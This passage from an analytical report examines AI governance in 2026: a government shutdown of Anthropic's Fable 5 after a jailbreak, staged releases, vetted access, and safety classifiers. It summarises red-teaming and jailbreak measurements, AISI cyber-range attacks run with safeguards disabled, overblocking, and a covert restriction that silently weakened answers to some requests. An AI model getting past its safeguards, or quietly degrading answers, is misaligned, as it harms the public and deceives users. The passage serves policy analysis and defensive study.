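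Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability that has already spread. That argument is very strong for released weights but weaker for a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw as soon as somebody finds a serious jailbreak. Attackers would still keep any answers they already have. The approach also has no obvious limit. Nearly every frontier model can do something dangerous, and Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

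One of the government's worries remained reasonable despite Anthropic's comparison. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and someone who had found one way around them might find a better one. That would be a good reason to test the model again, perhaps with Fable 5 offline for a few days. But it wouldn't explain a ban based on nationality, because the order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak.

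Concern about foreign intelligence is a better explanation for the ban. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

### The terms of the settlement

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

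Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the filter would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised officials computing power for government tests, a team of its own staff for joint research, and earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

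Some of Anthropic's commitments would also help it in the next dispute. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The four proposed criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. The first is the incremental-risk test, on which a jailbreak like Amazon's would score low. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. That might let it obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

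Commerce gave up its formal controls but kept a good deal of influence. After June 30, Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations should get the model.

### Objections to how the government acted

Many critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and so does Anthropic. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The critics object that the government acted in secret and without a published standard. President Trump's order on voluntary testing, signed ten days before the letter, had ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street argues that the letter imposed a licensing requirement anyway, with even less process.

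Members of both parties raised this with Kessler in July. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained about policy being made through private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler did not think more regulation meant more security, and said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That knowledge puts considerable pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary reviews.

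The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a better procedure. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and BIS would act only on a written finding from CAISI. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. In the Fable 5 case, the written finding would have mattered more than the expiry date, because Anthropic could have appealed against it and Congress would have seen the evidence. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it.

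The charge of favouritism is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for those measures "slim", though a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order when it came. R Street also points out that the government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, which could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5.

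None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, and it was also putting pressure on at least one other company. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But that request came before the launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after launching its model. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is right, Anthropic was punished even though it had followed the voluntary system.

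The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that had been using it to defend computer systems. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nobody has published an estimate of how much repair work the shutdown delayed. The damage to foreign customers' trust may last longer. R Street argues that the order showed other countries the benefits of building their own AI, which would leave the US government with fewer models it could switch off.

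### Licences and free speech

Congress could fix much of this by passing a proper licensing law, but the First Amendment's protection of speech would limit what such a law could do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might respond. Mark and Scher favour strict controls on dangerous models, and Scher works at MIRI, so the obstacles they concede deserve particular attention.

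The argument that code is speech comes from the fight over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export law required a licence before he could publish it. He argued that its source code was speech because it explained ideas to other researchers, and a district court agreed. An appeals court later declined to extend First Amendment protection to object code, the machine instructions that people can barely read. The case never became binding precedent. Two other appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), held that the First Amendment protects what code expresses, but that a court may also consider what the code does.

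Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms for training a model are probably protected as speech, because people write, read and discuss them, but that weights probably aren't, since nobody communicates by exchanging trillions of numbers. Their conclusion about weights seems broadly right for a company that publishes a model for people to use. It is less clear for a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study how the network works, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

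Text that somebody writes with a model is more likely to be protected, both as the user's own speech and because people have a right to receive information. A court may therefore treat a licensing law as a restriction on content if the law has regulators test whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the law applies regardless of content, the government would have to show only that it is substantially related to an important interest.

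Mark and Scher think a licensing law could pass even the harder test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Stopping a company from giving such groups access to a model with expert knowledge of weapons would seem easier to justify. They expect courts to be more sceptical if the danger is that humans might lose control of an AI system, because that harm is more speculative.

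A system that requires permission before speech must have procedural safeguards. Nobody knows whether a court would treat access to Fable 5 as speech, but if one did, the June order would fall well short of that requirement.

| What the First Amendment requires of a licensing scheme | The order of June 12 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval and refusal | Commerce published none |
| A prompt decision | Commerce approved some users of Mythos 5 after 14 days and withdrew the controls after 18 |
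| Access to a court | A customer sued; Anthropic did not |
| The government must justify a refusal | Commerce published no evidence |

Mark and Scher add that regulators would need new legislation, because American courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The need for legislation makes the most obvious remedy for the June order's legal problems the slowest one.

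A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend in court. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard it failed to meet in 1971 when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block an article in the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information.

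### What a similar order could not do

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a cloud service has none. That explains well why Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, but the shutdown showed that Anthropic itself was the chokepoint. The company was based in San Francisco, a court could punish its executives, and it ran the service everyone was using, which it switched off within hours. It didn't move abroad or publish the weights in protest, the escapes that Koonin says make AI companies so hard to supervise.

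The order controlled access to Anthropic's models, but the company kept them, and nothing in the letter stopped it from training better ones. Koonin could fairly say that he has always thought this kind of regulation possible.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people in dozens of countries would have had copies by Friday evening. Lutnick could have made the company take down its download page and perhaps stopped American cloud providers from hosting the model. But he would have had no power over the copies abroad, and anyone who had one could have removed the safeguards. Export regulations also generally exclude software that its developer has made widely available, and the January 2025 classification covered only closed models.

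Isaac Harris, director of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that the settlement left open what the administration would do about equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Throughout the nineteen days that Fable 5 was offline, anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 to reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed Commerce.

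## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer opens a model to more users or adds functions at each step, and checks between steps whether it is safe to go on. This matters because the developer can withdraw the model only while nobody else has the weights. A developer can stage a release on its own, even when governments can't agree on any limit.

Developers can stage a release in four ways, and they often combine them. They can stage by time, publishing weaker versions of a model months before the strongest one. They can stage by audience, giving the full model to a small group of trusted users before the public. They can stage by function, letting everyone use the model but blocking sensitive subjects such as virology until its filters improve. And they can stage by form, running the model on their own servers first and publishing the weights later.

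A staged release differs from permanent withholding because the developer intends to widen access and says what has to change first. It also differs from an ordinary product trial, in which a company looks for bugs and gauges demand. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model because it feared misuse. It also planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until there was enough computing capacity, but that limit was meant to manage supply rather than improve safety.

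Staged release makes a model safer only if each stage reveals something the developer didn't know, such as a way around the filters. Somebody must then use that information to improve the safeguards or repair the software that the model can attack. The developer must also be able to cancel the next stage. If that stage will launch on a fixed date whatever happens, or a rival has already published an equivalent model, staging can provide extra time at most.

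### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI introduced staged release in 2019 with a language model called GPT-2, because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

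OpenAI and its partners used those nine months for research. In May, the company released text from all four versions so that others could train detectors and look for bias. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, which suggested that publishing the largest would add little danger. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

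OpenAI learned from each stage and could have kept the largest version back. But two graduate students from Brown University had published a replica of it in August, so withholding it after that would have achieved little. Critics had complained from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity and keeping academics from studying the model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* counts GPT-2 and GPT-4 as earlier scares about open models that "came and went". That is a good reason to ask for evidence the next time a company calls its model dangerous, but a weak argument against staging, and the same article accepts that attacks on real software are a far more tangible risk.

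Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, argued in 2023 that developers have a range of options between secrecy and openness. Her scale starts with fully closed models and moves through gradual release, a hosted website, an interface for other companies' programs and downloadable weights to full publication, which includes the data and code. Each step toward openness lets outsiders study more of the model and leaves the developer with less control over it.

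### Mythos Preview and the first fifty partners

The most elaborate staged release so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) includes one of Anthropic's comparisons with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

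Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered up to $100 million of free use so that all of them could search their own products and open-source code for flaws before attackers had a similar model.

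Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release other models of the same class eventually, but only after developing safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first test the safeguards on a new Opus model, which posed less risk. That order was sensible because a filter that fails on a weaker model does less harm.

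At first, Anthropic restricted what its partners could tell others about their findings. In May, it began letting them warn anyone who might be exposed to similar flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). This correction was important because many of the people who needed to fix their software were not partners.

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's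 cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 suggests that Moonshot had one after only about four months.

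### One model in two versions

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

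The sudden change may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams, and the last tests may have finished that week. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic had not said in April how strong the safeguards would have to be, so outsiders could not check its judgment that it had met its own condition.

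Fable 5 and its restricted-access counterpart, Mythos 5, were staged by both audience and function. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, had no such filters for hacking.

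This was an improvement on the April arrangement, which had kept the public from using Mythos Preview even for ordinary programming. People could now have most of the benefits without waiting for the world's software to be repaired. However, the hacking ability was behind a filter on a public website, and anyone could try to get past it.

After the shutdown in June, Anthropic widened access in smaller steps.

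| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | About 85% fewer blocks on biology in Fable 5 | Everyone |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 scans code for flaws and suggests repairs | Business customers, without direct access to the model |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone for Fable, vetted users for Mythos |
| October 6 | Three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and later models | Security teams and some individuals, by application |
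| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone for Fable, vetted security and biomedical users for Mythos |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the August change was meant to stop the filters from blocking harmless biology. Fable 5 still didn't help with virology or toxicology. Staging by function should work this way, with developers starting with a broad restriction and narrowing it once they can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

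The code-scanning service is a cleverer idea. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it.

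Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the public and restricted versions together. The public no longer waits months for a model that partners already have, but it has no date for getting the restricted abilities. The staged release has become something closer to a permanent division between the public and vetted users.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI was also using two tiers by June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company vetted security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Later that month, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, though at the government's request.

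Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 was much simpler. In May the company announced the model, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning, and gave it to trusted testers while it ran more safety evaluations. Paying subscribers got it in August. Google did not use the delay to fix problems outside the company, which was the main purpose of Glasswing.

### How exceptional Mythos Preview was

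Restricting Mythos Preview made sense only if it could do things that attackers couldn't already do with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

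Three months would be a modest advance and thirteen a huge one, so the interval leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Some of the dispute, though, came from confusing Anthropic's two versions of Mythos Preview. Several early tests used an internal version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one partners received in April was much stronger. Some early benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum.

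Sceptics pointed to experiments with small, cheap models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another security company, Vidoc, tested two public models on a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Opus 4.6 found it in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none.

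AISLE's test was much easier than the original task, because the researchers had already picked out the right code from an entire operating system. The models also did worse on a repaired version of that code. Only one reliably recognised it as safe, and several invented new flaws in every run. A defender who used those models to search millions of lines of code would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

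The experiments do support a narrower criticism. Finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it are separate skills, and Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump only in writing exploits. Partners reported far more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, so the model may not account for the whole increase. In the heavily tested program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

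Anthropic therefore had good reason to restrict Mythos Preview, but much more because it could write exploits than because it could find flaws. The AISLE and Vidoc reports both left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was still ahead at building usable attacks. In the FreeBSD case, it fit more than 1,000 bytes of attack code into a space of about 304 bytes by splitting the code across 15 network requests. None of the models AISLE tested proposed that method, although the researchers said the models proposed others that would work.

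Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed people, that the company was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but thought the caution was probably justified. The safety and commercial motives could both be real. A chip shortage would explain why Anthropic limited Fable 5 for its subscribers, but not why it built filters specifically for hacking and biology.

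### Whether small advances need stages

Most new models are only slightly better than the ones people already use. If the public has used a nearly identical model for months without serious harm, a restricted trial of the new one will probably reveal little and will keep useful improvements from people outside the trial. A developer wouldn't need to release models in stages if its tests caught every dangerous ability and its filters stopped every misuse.

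No developer can yet find every flaw in a model before releasing it. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite the testing beforehand. Anthropic could repair the filter because the model was still on its own servers. A developer that hosts its model can therefore change or withdraw it even after a general release. The case for a cautious first stage is strongest when a mistake would do serious damage before anyone could withdraw the model.

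Small advances also add up. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks from Irregular, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 61.7% for version 5.1 and 76.3% for version 5.2. If the tasks stayed the same, three upgrades in seven months more than doubled the score. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could decide that each needed no new precautions. It would do better to compare the new model with the last one that defenders had time to prepare for.

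### Who decides who goes first

Early access to a model like Mythos Preview is valuable, and for months only Anthropic granted it. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for it. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they had an advantage over competitors that were still waiting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Secrecy may protect a water company from unwanted attention, but it makes favouritism hard to detect.

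Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. The partners were well chosen in one respect, since a repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. But a small hospital with its own badly written software got no direct help.

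Interconnects argues that the world can't keep relying on a single private company to decide the security of essential infrastructure. Anthropic partly agreed in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects, and it has since moved some way in that direction. Security teams have been able to apply for Mythos since October, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the US government helps vet applicants for the least restricted access. This vetting makes the company's choices less arbitrary, but it also gives Washington influence over which foreign power grid operators can use the best tools to test their defences.

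### Publishing the weights is the last stage

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in stages, offering the model over the internet in July 2026 and publishing the weights later. This is better than publishing them on the first day, because outsiders can test the hosted model while the company can still change its mind about releasing the weights. But a company may host a model first simply to earn money before anyone else can offer it.

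The timing of the next release shows how little the hosted stage can achieve. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after launching it, but AISI found only in December that the model matched Mythos 5 at hacking. By then Moonshot could no longer act on the finding.

The expense of running a large model may limit who can use it, even if its weights are open. In April, Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need around 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, which is more than most people who could download the file could afford. That would stop a teenager from running one at home. It is less of an obstacle if a hosting company runs the model and spreads the cost over many customers, and AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro were cheap.

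A developer can reverse almost every step in a staged release other than publishing the weights. Anthropic can tighten Fable's filters again or remove a partner, and it has already taken both models offline once. Moonshot can't restrict or withdraw weights that other people have copied. It would therefore be reasonable to withhold a powerful model's weights until outside testers have published their results, even if that takes longer than a month.

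## Vetted access, safeguards and monitoring of use

Restricted access means letting people use a model only through servers that its developer controls. The developer can then check who a user is, give different users different functions, screen requests and answers, keep records and ban accounts. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, first set out the idea in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed letting people use a trained model without giving them a file they could copy, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Withholding only part of the file works much less well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Anyone who found a substitute for that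 code online could use the model without restriction.

Shevlane's scheme needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those limits by altering the model or training a copy of it. For example, a quota on requests slows distillation, which means training a copy on the model's outputs. OpenAI set early use controls on GPT-3, a language model it put online for approved users in 2020. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

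### Deciding who gets which functions

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's software. The two requests can be identical, so a filter that checks only the text must allow both or block both. A provider that also vets its users can allow only the security team's request.

Anthropic vets people separately for each subject. It says security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for help with risky work such as finding vulnerabilities, but ransomware development is prohibited. For biologists, Anthropic planned a programme that would switch off the biology and chemistry filters but leave the hacking filters on. This design is sensible because a vaccine researcher rarely needs to write exploits, and if somebody steals the researcher's password, the hacking filters still apply to the thief.

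OpenAI also restricts access for accounts it assesses as higher risk. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of questions about hacking from these accounts, and OpenAI considers more context when monitoring them. This approach covers the great majority of users, who will never apply for vetted access. But it depends on the provider having some reason for suspicion, which it lacks when a criminal has just opened an account.

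Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "know your customer" checks, the banking term for establishing who clients are and looking more closely at the risky ones. Criminals still open bank accounts despite these checks, so their use in AI is unlikely to stop every malicious user. Confirming someone's identity does not establish what they intend, and a determined organisation can easily get past a weak check, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories did with 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Vetting is still useful because it makes attackers spend time on deception and gives the police a name to start from.

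### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 is the best-documented example of safeguards on a public model. Anthropic used several safeguards because it did not expect any one to be perfect. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can stop the main model from responding. It also analyses past use for patterns of misuse.

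When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mistaken blocks therefore do much less damage, because a student whose harmless chemistry question sets off the filter still gets a good answer. An attacker gets only the help that Opus 4.8 would have given anyway.

The hardest decision is which requests to block. In computer security, a question about fixing a bug is plainly harmless and a request to build a chain of exploits is plainly harmful, but searching for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it. Anthropic's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests. They also deliberately block some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

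Suppose users send 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off widens the safety margin by also blocking requests with lower scores.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
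|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (narrow margin) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 42% |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 300 | 77% |
| 20 (wide margin) | 98 | 2 | 1,500 | 94% |

Moving the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests but blocks 250 more harmless ones, or about 12 false alarms for each harmful request stopped. Moving it from 50 to 20 stops only 8 more harmful requests, with 150 false alarms for each. That many false alarms would be worth accepting to stop a pandemic, but not to stop spam. Because so few of the 10,000 requests are harmful, most of the people the filter blocks will be innocent even when it works well.

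The table assumes that harmful requests stay the same when the cut-off moves, but real attackers rephrase their requests, and those who get through are likely to be the most skilled. The margin also helps against rephrasing, because a minor jailbreak may get somebody past the edge of the filter but only into the margin, where the answers are mostly harmless. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks.

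### Complaints about overblocking

Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 at launch but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The classifier that Anthropic added after the June shutdown made this problem worse for programmers.

The filters were broadest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why legitimate and dangerous work in the field are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can present dangerous work as research of this kind, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give them help unavailable elsewhere.

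Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. These changes produced the 85% fall in biology blocks that Anthropic reported in August 2026. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but professional biologists still could not use it for research or drug development.

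That is a large improvement for ordinary users, but judging the new filter also requires knowing what share of harmful requests it misses. In the invented example, a company could cut false alarms by 80% just by raising the cut-off from 20 to 50, but five times as many harmful requests would get through. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and that it checked the classifier would still generally catch the risky ones. Miss rates from before and after the change would have shown how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser filter.

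Outside testers have begun to measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rates models on both, including when testers use common adversarial techniques. Both measures are needed because a model could get a perfect score for refusals by refusing everything.

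Anthropic's worst mistake was to restrict Fable 5 in a way that users couldn't see. The 319-page system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The day after launch, following an outcry from researchers, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

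Secrecy has a real benefit, since someone who doesn't know that a filter has fired can't use its reactions to work out what triggers it. But users may rely on a deliberately bad answer, and they can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Secret restrictions also give users reason to suspect that any other poor answer is deliberate. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

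### How well the safeguards hold

Every known safeguard fails in some cases. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaking slow and expensive enough that it can detect attackers before they do much damage.

By that standard, Fable 5 did well. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent it harmful requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none of the requests. However, these were single requests, whereas a patient attacker would hold a longer conversation.

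The research organisation FAR.AI published a more independent comparison in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300.

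AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so its safeguards can be broken. OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the model needed its outer layers of protection. On the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI chose the tests, so these figures are better for comparing its two models than for predicting what a real attacker would achieve.

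Even a very low failure rate isn't enough if attackers can keep trying. The security company Gray Swan attacks models with requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

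Attempts aren't independent in practice, because attackers learn from failure and some approaches never work. One success may also yield only a small part of what a weapon requires. But the calculation still shows why a provider needs monitoring as well as filters. If the provider bans an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker has to keep finding new accounts, and a 1.4% failure rate becomes much more tolerable.

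A test in December 2026 showed how much now depends on these safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the two models' hacking safeguards and told them to take control of the company's research systems. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

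The test made the attack easier than it would often be in practice. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one of Windows' important protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones. Even so, many criminals would pay for the ability to break into a hardened network for the price of a hotel room. AISI measured the models' abilities, not how hard it would be to get past their safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. It does mean that a failure of the safeguards would be much more serious than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

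### Rating a jailbreak

Companies and governments need a way to tell trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones, as Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department showed. After the shutdown, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief. A jailbreak scores high on all four criteria if it gives even experts much more capability than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, succeeds on the first or second try, and can already be found online.

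The rating is supposed to determine how fast a company reacts. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws.

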